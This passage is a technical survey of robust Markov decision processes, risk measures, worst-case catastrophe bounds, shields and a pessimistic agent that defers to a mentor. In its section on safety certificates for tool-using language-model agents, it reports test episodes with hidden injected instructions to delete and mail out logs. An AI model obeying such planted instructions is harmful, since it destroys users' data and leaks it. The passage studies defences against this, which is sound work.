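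Another family of uncertainty sets assumes that all transitions depend on a few shared factors. Each state and action has fixed weights $u_{sa}(i)$, and its next-state distribution is the weighted average $\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\,w^i$ of uncertain factor distributions $w^i$. For example, a patient's response to several treatments might depend on a few underlying health factors. Goyal and Grand-Clément, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity* (2023), call the model "significantly less conservative" than earlier approaches and give an efficient way to solve it when each factor varies separately.

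Grand-Clément's later notes qualify this. When the reward does not depend on the next state, every fixed policy has the same worst-case return over the factor set as over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The adversary minimizes the return by making each factor put as much probability as possible on low-value states, and those are the same states wherever the agent is, so the same factors are worst for every state. This result is compatible with the earlier claim if the earlier comparison was with larger rectangular sets. When rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating even one policy is NP-hard with a single factor.

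Ho and colleagues keep the states separate but make the actions within a state share a budget. The deviations of all actions from the nominal model may add up to at most $\kappa$. Their algorithms solve such problems several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers and are often slower than ordinary MDP methods by only a logarithmic factor. The gain in return can be considerable. In the machine example with clean logs for both actions, separate total variation balls of radius 0.01 gave a best worst-case return of 50.3. If the two hazards together can be at most 0.01, an operator who tosses a fair coin at every step faces a hazard of at most 0.005, for a worst-case return of

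$$\frac{0.95}{1-0.99\times0.995}\approx 63.5.$$

Choosing between the two ways of running the machine by coin flip helps only because the uncertainty set excludes the possibility that both are more dangerous than estimated from the logs. If a crack in the casing makes both more dangerous, the coin flip does not protect the operator.

For sets without such structure, research has concentrated on methods that improve a policy in small steps. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, review this work and report that methods which find the true worst case require substantial computation, although evaluation takes polynomial time for one family of linked sets. They instead let the agent learn. They consider the average reward per step over an unlimited run, with an adversary who must commit to one model. In this setting, a policy is robust-optimal if its total regret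 grows more slowly than the length of the run, whichever model in the set is true. Such a policy eventually does as well as if it had known the model, so the planner never needs to compute the worst case.

A policy that learns by exploring can do badly for a long time, so Wang and Si also construct one that starts with the best policy for a candidate worst-case model and begins to learn only if incoming data contradict that model. The shortfall in its total reward then stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs.

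Neither policy helps much against catastrophe. The existence result assumes weak communication, which roughly means that no mistake permanently cuts the agent off from the states that matter. A machine that an operator can keep working through maintenance, or break permanently by running it hard, violates this condition. If instead every action risks breaking the machine, it eventually breaks under every policy, and every policy has an average reward of 0. Wang and Si also prove that without structural conditions, there are problems in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to the length of the run.

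### Sets that are larger than the data require

Rectangularity adds more excess caution when the planner builds the uncertainty set from data. Suppose a courier has completed a 100-stage route 300 times without an accident. The table gives the lowest chance of surviving the next run for each way the planner can use this log.

| Use of the log | Worst-case chance of surviving one run |
|---|---|
| Treat the whole run as one step with one hazard | 99.0% |
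| One joint likelihood region for the 100 hazards | 81% |
| A separate prior for each stage, 5th percentile | 68% |
| A 95% region for each stage, all at their worst | 37% |
| The same regions, widened to hold jointly with 95% confidence | 8% |

The first row uses the same calculation as the likelihood region for one hazard, with 300 clean runs in place of 300 clean steps. The last row uses the same log and gives a 92% chance of disaster. The joint region, sized here by the standard large-sample approximation, allows a high hazard at one stage only if the hazards at other stages are low. Wang and Si point out that joint regions of this kind are inherently non-rectangular, and a planner using value iteration has to replace them with something like the last two rows.

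The third row is a Bayesian calculation. It starts with a uniform prior on each stage's hazard, updates it on 300 clean visits, and takes the chance of survival that the route exceeds with 95% probability. This lowers the worst-case probability of disaster from 92% to 32%, which is still much higher than the 1% in the first row because separate uniform priors for 100 stages amount to a strong initial belief that nobody would survive the route.

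Uncertainty sets can be too large even at a single state. Suppose an operator maintains a machine that can move to any of 19 equally good working conditions or to Broken, and 300 steps have passed without a breakdown. A total variation ball has to cover errors in the probability of every group of next states, and there are about a million groups. The usual bound, which adds up the chance of an error for each group, gives a radius of 0.168 for 95% confidence. The ball then allows a breakdown hazard of 0.168, and the worst-case return of maintenance is 5.1. But only the probability of Broken matters for planning, because the working conditions are equally good. With a prior equivalent to one observation of each next state, the hazard is at most 0.0094 with 95% probability, about 18 times smaller, and the worst-case return is 46.7.

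Most of this reduction comes from bounding a single quantity. An ordinary one-sided confidence limit on the breakdown hazard, 0.0099, is almost as low as the Bayesian one. Petrik and Russell (2019) built a method on the same principle. Derman and colleagues describe it as starting from a posterior distribution over transitions and shaping the ambiguity set around the optimal value functions, to guard against errors that would lower the return. The sets are tighter, but the method must solve a series of optimisation problems, works on a fixed batch of data and assumes that one unchanging model produced it.

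The prior also matters most where the data are least informative. If the planner's prior gives Broken one hundredth of an imaginary observation instead of one, the 95% limit on its hazard falls from 0.0094 to about 0.00001. The 300 clean steps are consistent with both priors.

Derman and colleagues wanted a method that could adapt to a changing environment. Their agent updates its posterior as it acts and computes robust values around the current estimate. Before choosing an action, it adds random noise to each action's value, with more noise for actions it has tried less often. In their experiments, this was less conservative than using a fixed uncertainty set and adapted faster to changed dynamics. The noise is a drawback for an agent that could break something permanently, because it can lead the agent to try actions it knows little about.

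### Judging actions by their worst outcome

An older line of work took caution further and ignored probabilities altogether. In 1994, Matthias Heger proposed a learning rule that judges each action by the worst result that can follow from it. The agent keeps an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, starts it high, and after each step updates it to

$$\hat Q(s,a)\leftarrow\min\Big\{\hat Q(s,a),\ r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\Big\},$$

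where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next state. The estimate can only fall. In the language of robust MDPs, the agent plans against a set that contains every distribution over the next states that are possible at all, however improbable.

Suppose an agent can stay at home for a return of 5 or take a trip that returns 10 but ends in a crash, worth 0, one time in a million. Heger's rule assigns the trip a value of 10 until the first crash and 0 from then on, so the agent takes the trip until it crashes once and would never take it again. A faulty sensor that reports a crash has the same permanent effect. The rule therefore makes the agent extremely cautious, but only about disasters it has already experienced.

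In 2003, Chris Gaskett tested the rule in a grid world with a cliff, where the environment sometimes forced the agent to make exploratory moves. He found the rule so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Presumably this is because, if forced moves can come at any time, an unlucky series of them leads over the cliff from almost anywhere, so a careful path has nearly the same worst outcome as a careless one.

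Gaskett proposed a milder rule, which replaces the value of the next state by a mixture,

$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\beta)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\beta\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big],$$

and updates the estimate towards this target as ordinary Q-learning does. The agent in effect assumes that with probability $\beta$ its next action will be the worst one available. With $\beta=0$ the rule is ordinary Q-learning.

Suppose a five-step path along a cliff edge returns 10 and an inland path returns 8. At each step along the edge, the worst action is fatal, so the edge path is worth $10(1-\beta)^5$. Inland, one wrong move does little harm, so the value stays close to 8. The agent switches to the inland path when $\beta$ exceeds about 0.044. This works better than adding the same risk of a fail state to every action, because the assumed danger is larger where a mistake would be fatal. However, it only covers mistakes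 by the agent. If a machine might break under every action, the worst action is just running it hard. The rule also adds no caution about hazards the learner has not experienced.

### Percentiles over models

A planner with a probability distribution over models can also ignore the least likely bad ones. The percentile criterion looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return $y$ such that

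$$\Pr_{P}\big[R(\pi,P)\ge y\big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where the probability is over models, usually from a Bayesian posterior. With $\delta=0.05$, the policy's expected return is at least $y$ in 95% of the probability.

A policy's percentile return is closely related to its worst-case return. Simeone considers every set that contains the true outcome with the required probability, and proves that a quantile of a random utility equals the highest worst-case utility among these sets. The proof also works with models in place of outcomes. The percentile return is then the policy's worst-case return over whichever set of models with at least 95% probability makes that return highest. It is never lower than the worst-case return over a 95% set that the planner fixed in advance, which is why it softens the method. It also removes the ties described in the previous section if the doomed models have a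 total probability below 5%.

The same feature makes it unreliable against catastrophe. Suppose an action returns 10 in models with a total probability of 0.96, and leads to certain catastrophe, with a return of 0, in the other 4%. Its percentile return is 10, so the planner prefers it to a safe 7 and accepts a 4% chance of disaster. In general, a percentile return of $y$ only guarantees that the overall probability of catastrophe is at most

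$$\delta+\frac{G-y}{G+M},$$

where $G$ and $-M$ are again the highest returns of runs without and with a catastrophe. The first term stays however high $y$ is. Averaging over the worst 5% of models instead of taking the percentile gives the risky action a value of (0.04 × 0 + 0.01 × 10)/0.05 = 2, and the planner chooses the safe option.

Planning with a distribution over models is also hard. Grand-Clément notes that even maximising the average return is intractable in general with just two candidate models.

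### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), written $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the mean return over the worst $\alpha$ share of runs. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it becomes the worst possible return, as in Heger's rule.

Take an option that returns 10, except that it ends in catastrophe, with a return of 0, with probability 0.01. Its average is 9.9. The worst 5% of runs consist of all the catastrophes and four times as many normal runs, so

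$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.05}=\frac{0.01\times 0+0.04\times 10}{0.05}=8.$$

The 5% quantile of the return is 10, the same as if no catastrophe were possible. This is better than a safe return of 7, so the planner takes the risk.

The CVaR falls with every increase in the risk. For this choice the planner accepts a catastrophe probability of up to 1.5%, while a planner who maximises the average accepts up to 30%. As long as the probability stays below $\alpha$, using CVaR has the same effect as averaging with the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by $1/\alpha$. At 5%, a catastrophe that returns 0 instead of 10 counts as if it returned −190. By picking $\alpha$, the designer therefore decides how much ordinary gain makes up for a disaster, as with a penalty.

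CVaR also gives a better guarantee than the average. If a policy has a CVaR of $C$, higher than $-M$, its catastrophes must all lie within the worst $\alpha$ share of runs, and so

$$p\;\le\;\alpha\,\frac{G-C}{G+M}.$$

This bound is always at least as tight as the earlier one based on average return. For the long way, which returns 8 and ends in catastrophe one time in 1,000, the average gave a bound of 0.2. The 5% CVaR is 7.84 and gives a bound of 0.0108, still about ten times the true value. The shortcut, with a catastrophe probability of 0.1, has a 5% CVaR of 0, so the driver takes the long way even without a penalty. If the shortcut's probability were 0.01, its CVaR would be 8 and the driver would take it, even though catastrophe would be ten times as likely as on the long way.

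These numbers assume that the model is right. CVaR is nevertheless itself a worst case over models. Grand-Clément gives the standard equivalence,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb E_Q[X]\;:\;0\le Q(\omega)\le \tfrac1\alpha P(\omega)\ \text{for every outcome }\omega\Big\},$$

in which the adversary may make any outcome up to $1/\alpha$ times as probable as it is under $P$. In the example, it raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.01 to 0.2, and the average is again 8. An outcome with probability zero stays at zero, so CVaR offers no protection against a catastrophe that the model leaves out.

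The entropic value at risk, a stricter relative of CVaR, replaces the limit on each outcome's probability with a KL ball of radius $\ln(1/\alpha)$ around $P$. At 5% it allows the catastrophe probability to rise from 0.01 to about 0.77, which makes the gamble worth 2.3. The planner would choose the gamble over a safe 7 only if the catastrophe probability under $P$ were below about six in a million. A criterion can therefore be much more cautious than CVaR at the same nominal 5%, so the percentage alone is a poor measure of how much risk it accepts.

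### Risk over a whole run or step by step

When CVaR is applied to the return of a whole run, the adversary can multiply the probability of any run by at most $1/\alpha$. It must spread this one budget of distortion over all the steps, so the ambiguity set is not rectangular, and finding the best policy is hard. A common alternative, nested CVaR, applies the criterion at every step to the reward plus the value of the next state. The adversary can then multiply the probability of each next state by up to $1/\alpha$, separately at every state and action. This set is rectangular, so robust value iteration solves the problem.

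The two versions can give very different values. Suppose an agent earns 1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, at each of 100 steps. Its total is usually close to 90, and the 5% CVaR of the total is about 84. The nested version averages the worst 5% of outcomes at each step, which is always 0, so it values the whole run at 0. It is far too cautious about ordinary noise because, like the courier's rectangular planner, it assumes bad luck at every step.

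Nested CVaR can be more lenient than the CVaR of the whole run when catastrophes are rare. For example, suppose a run has six stages, each with a 0.01 chance of catastrophe, and returns 10 if it avoids catastrophe throughout and 0 otherwise. The total probability of catastrophe is 5.9%, so the worst 5% of runs are all catastrophes and the CVaR of the whole run is 0. In the nested version, the adversary can raise the chance of catastrophe at each stage only to 0.2, so the value is $10\times0.8^6$, or about 2.6. An agent using nested CVaR would therefore choose the run over a guaranteed return of 2.

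Both calculations use the same distribution of returns, but the nested value also depends on when the agent learns that it has survived each stage. Grand-Clément reports that this dependence on timing is nearly unavoidable. Under fairly general assumptions, a criterion that works step by step and depends only on the distribution of the return must belong to the entropic family, which averages an exponential function of the return. If the criterion must also scale with the rewards, so that doubling every reward doubles the value, only the ordinary average and the worst possible outcome remain.

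## Bounding the worst-case probability of catastrophe directly

A designer can keep the ambiguity set and stop trying to express safety through the reward. The designer sets a limit $p$ on the worst-case catastrophe probability and looks for the highest worst-case return among the policies that respect it:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb P^{\pi,P}(\text{catastrophe})\le p.$$

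If the worst-case probability of catastrophe is bounded directly, the reward only has to describe the task. The designer sets the tolerated risk explicitly, whereas a bound derived from the return depends on a penalty and on how high the return of a good run can be.

### The recursion for the worst-case probability

Write $\beta(s)$ for the lowest worst-case probability of catastrophe that any policy can achieve from state $s$. With a rectangular set, it satisfies

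$$\beta(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is catastrophic,}\\[2pt] \displaystyle\min_a\max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\beta(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The table sets this beside the recursion for the worst-case return $v$.

| | Worst-case return | Worst-case catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a catastrophic state | The sum of its rewards, 0 for Broken | 1 |
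| Agent's choice | The action with the highest value | The action with the lowest value |
| Worst model | Moves probability towards low values | Moves probability towards high values |
| Added at each step | The reward | Nothing |
| Weight on the next value | $\gamma$ | 1 |
| Number of solutions | One | Possibly many, of which the smallest is correct |

The last row follows from the missing discount factor. If a maintained machine never breaks, the equation for maintenance is $\beta=\beta$, which every number between 0 and 1 solves, but the correct answer is the smallest solution, 0. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also takes the smallest solution as the probability of reaching a target against an adversary.

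The planner finds the smallest solution by starting from 0 in every non-catastrophic state and iterating. After $k$ rounds, the result is the worst-case probability of catastrophe within $k$ steps. For the machine with nominal hazards and a total variation radius of 0.05, the first round gives 0.05 for maintenance and 0.055 for running hard, so $\beta$ for Working is the smaller value, 0.05. The second round gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, and the hundredth gives 0.994. Stopping early underestimates the danger of an unlimited run.

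*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that PRISM and Storm implement robust value iteration for probabilities of this kind. In *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026), Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues give an exact method for rectangular ambiguity sets defined by linear inequalities, including total variation balls. To check a fixed policy, they treat probability as a flow. One unit enters at the starting state and splits at each state in proportions that the adversary picks from the ambiguity set, until it reaches states that are certainly safe or certainly doomed. A single linear program finds the smallest amount that can reach the safe states, in polynomial time. They also prove that a policy without memory or randomness can achieve the lowest worst-case probability of catastrophe. This no longer holds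 when the agent also seeks reward.

### Robust shielding

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the recursion to protect an agent while it is still learning. A shield is a filter that lets only certain actions pass from an agent to its environment. Most earlier shields required exact transition probabilities, but the new construction works from samples, in four steps.

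1. **Learn a set of models.** Sample each state and action many times and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, for every transition probability. If each interval misses the truth with probability at most $\tau$ and there are $\psi$ transitions, the set contains the true model with probability at least $1-\psi\tau$.
2. **Compute the bound.** Run robust value iteration on this set to get $\beta$. If $\beta$ exceeds $p$ in the starting state, no shield exists for this set and this limit.
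3. **Give the agent a violation budget $y$.** The budget starts at $p$ and is the probability of catastrophe that the agent may still incur.
4. **Restrict the choices.** At every step the agent picks an action $a$, possibly at random, and a budget $v(s')$ for each possible next state. Each $v(s')$ must be at least $\beta(s')$, and the worst-case average of the next budget must not exceed the current one:

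$$\mathbb E_{(a,v)}\Big[\max_{q\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')\,v(s')\Big]\le y.$$

The budget in a catastrophic state is 1 because $\beta$ is 1 there. The average budget at any later time is therefore at least the probability that a catastrophe has happened by then. Since the average never rises above its starting value under any model in the set, that probability never exceeds $p$.

Suppose the limit is 5% in the variant of the machine where running hard earns 3 per step with a hazard between 0 and 0.015, and maintenance is safe. After one hard step, the budget $v$ of a surviving machine must satisfy 0.015 + 0.985$v$ ≤ 0.05, so it falls to 0.036. A second hard step lowers it to 0.021 and a third to 0.006. The operator may take a fourth hard step only with probability 0.40 and must maintain the machine from then on. The worst-case probability of a breakdown is then exactly 5%. The worst-case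 return is about 92.5, the highest possible within the limit, compared with 121 for running hard without a limit and 90 for maintenance alone.

Step 1 raises the problem of disasters that nobody has seen. After 300 clean maintenance steps, the 95% interval for the hazard runs from 0 to 0.012. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that no number of clean samples can prove a transition impossible. They therefore assume in some experiments that the learner knows which transitions are possible, and in others that every possible transition has at least a minimum probability $p_{\min}$. With $p_{\min}=0.001$, about 3,700 clean steps would let the learner treat a breakdown as impossible. If the true hazard were 0.0005, that assumption would be false, and the machine would have a 39% chance of breaking within 1,000 steps. The assumption is therefore dangerous for rare catastrophes unless the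 designer has independent reasons for the value of $p_{\min}$.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows the shield keeps the probability of catastrophe at or below $p$ under every model in the set, and that the agent always has a permitted choice. The proof requires a finite number of safety-relevant states and a function $\beta$ that is at most $p$ in the starting state. In every state, $\beta(s)$ only has to be at least as large as the recursion's right-hand side, so a cautious approximation is also safe. If the learned set contains the true model, the guarantee holds in the real system both during and after training.

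They also prove that the shield excludes little that is useful. For every policy that respects the limit under all models in the set, some policy that follows the shield earns nearly as much. With rewards between $-Z$ and $Z$, the difference in discounted return is at most

$$\frac{2Z\epsilon}{1-\gamma},\qquad \epsilon=\frac{e}{e+p-\beta(s_0)},$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $e$ is the largest amount by which $\beta$ exceeds the exact solution. If $e$ is 0.001, the margin $p-\beta(s_0)$ is 0.049 and rewards are at most 1, then $\epsilon$ is 0.02, and the guaranteed difference at $\gamma=0.99$ is at most 4. If $\beta$ is exact, nothing is lost.

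This result also assumes that the starting state has some margin, meaning $\beta(s_0) < p$, and that if the shield observes only part of the state, each history it observes corresponds to a single full history. Without the second assumption, a good safe policy might use details that the shield can't observe, and the shield couldn't certify it. One of the paper's test problems violates this assumption because a randomly changing data buffer affects the reward but is hidden from the shield, though the safety guarantee still applies there.

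A last theorem bounds how much reward the shielded agent loses compared with the best safe policy for the true model. The loss shrinks to zero as data accumulate and $\beta$ approaches the exact solution, but the bound is loose for moderate amounts of data. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$, a safety margin of 0.05 and an error of only 0.0001 in the learned transition probabilities, the upper bound on the loss is at least 83 out of a possible 100. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how much reward the agent loses by using the shield.

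### Experiments with learned shields

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested six simulated problems.

| Problem | Violation | Highest permitted probability | States in the shield's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | More than 50 uses of the fast action | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, alternative | Danger level above 20 | 50% | 2,222 |
| Bomb grid | Entering a bomb cell | 50% | 225 |
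| Bomb grid with medics | Not getting treatment within 10 steps of a bomb | 1% | 4,950 |
| Pacman | Meeting the ghost | 5% | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | Meeting the ghost | 50% | 4,624 |

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, uncertainty sets with 95% confidence, and agents trained with PPO. One baseline shield used the true transition probabilities, and another used the estimated probabilities as if they were exact. Of the two robust shields, only one was given the possible transitions in advance.

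The robust shields met the required safety levels throughout. Their rewards were low with few samples and approached those of the baseline with full knowledge as samples accumulated. The shield built on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes, for example in Pacman. With the fewest samples, the robust shields sometimes could not be built. In slippery Pacman, the learned sets were so wide that no policy could meet even a 50% limit.

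These results support the method, but the samples are too small to confirm a strict limit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety on 15 episodes for each of three training runs. Even 45 episodes without a violation would only rule out violation rates above about 6%, which is higher than the 5% limit for Pacman and much higher than the 1% limit for the grid with medics. Four of the six limits also permit a violation in half of all runs, far more than a designer would accept for a real catastrophe.

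### Certificates for any controller

An agent behind this shield must track its own budget. A simpler shield lists the permitted actions in each state and lets the agent choose among them. The bound must hold even if the agent chooses the most dangerous permitted action, so the recursion takes a maximum over these actions instead of a minimum.

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, build such shields for language-model agents that call tools, some of which do irreversible damage. The state consists of a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory. The ambiguity sets come from logs. If an action has too few logged uses in a state, its set there contains every distribution over its possible results. The algorithm starts with all actions permitted and removes one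 at a time until the worst-case risk is below the limit.

On a small grid where the true probabilities were known, the true worst-case risk stayed below the certified risk in all 100 datasets at each of two sample sizes. The certificates were cautious. With 12,000 logged episodes, certified risk averaged 7.4% and true risk averaged 0.8%. This is partly because the confidence bound protects equally against errors in common and rare events. For a single action with 300 clean steps, it would allow a hazard of 0.078, compared with 0.012 for the Clopper–Pearson interval.

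In a simulated file system, harmful sequences of calls never appeared in the logs. A shield that treated the estimates as exact certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversarial controller caused harm every time. The robust shield blocked 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and action, and the same adversary never caused harm. Baheri and Wei then ran six language-model agents and a scripted agent with the robust shield for 150 episodes each. Some episodes included an attack through hidden instructions to delete and mail out logs. Without the shield, 0 to 84.7% of episodes were unsafe, depending on the agent. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe.

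### Limits on expected cost

Much of the literature limits cost instead of probability. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, give the usual form of a robust constrained MDP. The agent maximises its worst-case return subject to

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le B,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a step and $B$ the limit. As with the earlier return of 1 or 0, the expected cost equals the probability of catastrophe if entering a catastrophic state costs 1, nothing else costs anything, and there is no discounting. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this equality in their proofs, charging each step the probability that the next state is catastrophic.

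Discounting gives late breakdowns little weight here, as it does in the return. With a hazard of 0.001 and $\gamma=0.99$, the expected cost of running hard is only about 0.09, so a limit of 0.1 would allow it. When costs add up over a run, a limit on the expected cost can also allow many disasters. If a run counts as a disaster when its cost reaches 100, a limit of 25 guarantees only that at most a quarter of runs are disasters.

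Algorithms for ordinary constrained MDPs often replace the limit with an adjustable penalty per unit of cost, as the Lagrangian algorithms in the earlier robot tests do. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that this approach relies on strong duality, meaning that the problem with the best penalty has the same optimal value as the original problem. Ma and colleagues prove that strong duality can fail in the robust case, so methods that search for the right penalty may miss the best policy within the limit. They add that such methods may still work in some cases, and that other researchers have proved strong duality for a different class of policies. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) traces the failure to the achievable frequencies of states and actions, which no longer form a convex set when there is an adversary. Ma and colleagues therefore work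 on the constrained problem directly. Their algorithm converges to a policy that is approximately optimal and meets the limits within a chosen tolerance.

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, also found that the agent may need memory even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. In their example, an agent passes through one of two rooms, each with an unknown probability between 0.45 and 0.55. One room gives a reward of 1 and the other a safety credit of 1. In a final room, the agent chooses between another reward and another credit. It needs an expected credit of at least 1 in the worst model. An agent that remembers the first room can choose whichever it has not yet received, so every run earns one reward and one credit. An agent without memory must choose the credit with probability at least 0.55, so its worst-case return is at most 0.9.

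They fix this by making the state include the credit still needed. For total variation, chi-square and KL uncertainty sets, the resulting algorithm finds a policy whose return and safety are both within $\varepsilon$ of their targets, using a number of samples proportional to $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. For episodes of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.001, the factor $H^5/\varepsilon^2$ is $10^{16}$. The added memory also helps less with catastrophes. If the only cost is 1 on entering a catastrophic state, the running total stays at 0 until the catastrophe happens, however many risks the agent has taken. The violation budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues does record those risks, because it tracks probability.

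A tolerance matters more when the limit is small. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which allows a small violation, from strict feasibility, which allows none. If the limit on the probability of catastrophe is 1% and the tolerance is also 1%, a relaxed guarantee permits a probability of 2%. The designer can plan for a limit of $p-\varepsilon$ instead, if some policy meets that tighter limit.

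Wan and colleagues offer a weaker assurance. They replace the worst case over models with a weighted combination over levels of disturbance and prove that the two problems are equivalent under certain conditions on the weights, including that the combination covers the models with the lowest reward and the highest cost. In practice, they learn the weights with a neural network and estimate the effect of disturbances by adding random noise to the state. They report better safety and control in simulated tasks, but the theorem does not bound the probability of disaster for the trained policies.

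### When no policy meets the limit

A planner who minimises the worst-case probability of a breakdown chooses maintenance at every radius for which survival is possible, and so avoids the reversal seen with worst-case return. At $\rho=0.05$, however, even maintenance has a 99.4% worst-case probability of a breakdown over 100 steps, so no policy meets a limit of 1%.

Maximising worst-case return at this radius gives a policy of running the machine hard, with a value of 15.5. Nothing in that output shows the operator that the machine almost certainly breaks in the worst model. With a limit $p$ on the worst-case probability of catastrophe, the calculation stops because the lowest achievable probability, $\beta(s_0)=0.994$, exceeds $p$, so the designer learns that no policy qualifies and how low the risk can go.

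Many algorithms lose this information. Kushwaha and colleagues, like most of the field, assume that at least one policy meets every limit. If none does, a method that adjusts a penalty weight will increase it indefinitely, and the designer gets whatever policy the learner has when training stops. Computing $\beta$ before training avoids this problem.

What the designer should do next depends on why the limit is out of reach.

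If the ambiguity set is wide because data are scarce, more data can help. Maintenance meets a 1% limit over 100 steps only if its worst-case hazard is at most 0.0001 per step, and establishing that takes about 30,000 steps without a catastrophe. In slippery Pacman, larger samples made a shield possible.

Shortening the task can also keep the risk within the limit. With a worst-case hazard of 0.001 per step, the operator can run the machine for 10 steps within a 1% limit, and could then stop for an inspection. With a hazard of 0.05, this does not help, because a single step already carries a 5% risk.

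The designer can also give the agent an action that hands control to a human and ends the episode safely. Baheri and Wei include such an action and show that any limit on the probability of catastrophe is then achievable, because an agent that always stops has zero risk. This works only if stopping is safe, which it is not for an aircraft in flight.

Suppose the operator can switch the machine off for a return of 0. At $\rho=0.05$ and a limit of 1%, the operator can maintain the machine for one step with probability 0.2 and otherwise switch it off, for a worst-case return of 0.18. Running it hard for one step with probability 0.182 returns 0.182, so the return-maximising policy within the limit still runs it hard. The limit caps the damage from the reversal but does not remove it, because the policy uses the permitted risk on the action that earns the most reward per unit of risk.

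Finally, the designer can raise the limit or narrow the ambiguity set. Either change may be reasonable, for instance if the radius of 0.05 was a guess. But it should be a deliberate decision by someone who knows that the original requirement failed.

### Labelled catastrophes and modelled dynamics

To compute $\beta$, the designer must say which states are catastrophic and describe how the agent could reach them. The model can leave out everything else. In Pacman, the 28 free cells allow up to $2^{28}$ arrangements of coins, but coins do not affect whether the ghost catches the player, so the shield needs only the 4,624 combinations of positions and directions.

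Baheri and Wei require a list of possible next states for every action. Adding impossible states only makes the certificate more cautious, but omitting a possible one breaks the guarantee. Their yes-or-no facts must also capture everything in the past that affects what happens next. When they deleted the fact recording whether the agent had confirmation, a statistical test detected the omission in 4 of the 7 state-action combinations it could examine. They stress that such a test can show that a choice of facts is inadequate but can't prove it adequate. A designer can allow for small errors by widening the sets. If the past can shift the next-state probabilities by up to $\eta$ in total absolute difference, the certified risk over $T$ steps rises by at most $T\eta/2$, or 5 percentage points for $T=10$ and $\eta=0.01$.

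No such allowance covers harms the designer has not labelled. In the file-system test, harm means writing or deleting in the protected directory without authorisation, or deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. An agent that read a password and mailed it out without deleting anything would not count as causing harm, and the certified risk would still be zero.

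## An agent that avoids catastrophes nobody has described

A shield protects only against harms that its designer has labelled. Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that needs no labels. It maximises worst-case return, and they prove that it is very unlikely ever to cause an event that has never happened before, even one that nobody thought of. The proof relies on a particular ambiguity set and a mentor who can take over.

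### A worst case over whole worlds

The agent uses world-models rather than states to describe its environment. Each world-model gives the probability of the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far and the action just taken. A single world-model can therefore describe a machine that wears out with age, or one that breaks on the thousandth start. The agent starts with a countable list of world-models, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Models that gave a higher probability to what happened gain weight. The list can include every model that a computer program can simulate, so it is a mild assumption that the true model is on it.

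Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter multiply the discounted return by $1-\gamma$ so that it also lies between 0 and 1. Maintaining the machine for ever, which was worth 90 in earlier sections, is worth 0.9 on this scale.

A number $\beta$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the catastrophe probability $\beta(s)$ of the previous section) sets the agent's pessimism. At each step, the agent ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and then smaller ones, an agent with $\beta=0.95$ takes the top three. These models form the ambiguity set $\mathcal M_t$, and the agent's own policy is

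$$\pi_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_t}V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$ from now on. Each member of the set is a complete world, so the set is not rectangular.

### Deferring to a mentor

An agent this pessimistic would rarely try anything new, and might never find out what works. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe, who chooses the action whenever the agent asks. The agent keeps a second list of weights, over the policies the mentor might be following.

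To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor policy at random, in proportion to their weights, and computes the return $X$ that this mentor would get in this world. It compares $X$ with its own worst-case return $Y$ and defers if $X>Y+Z$, where $Z$ is a fresh positive random number, for example one drawn evenly between 0 and 2. With $X=0.9$ and $Y=0.5$, it defers with probability 20%. This rule never makes the agent defer when $Y$ is at least as large as $X$.

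The agent also defers whenever $Y=0$, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition. This happens when every policy has zero value in at least one model in the set. All policies then tie in the worst case, so an ordinary maximin planner would pick one arbitrarily, but this agent hands over control.

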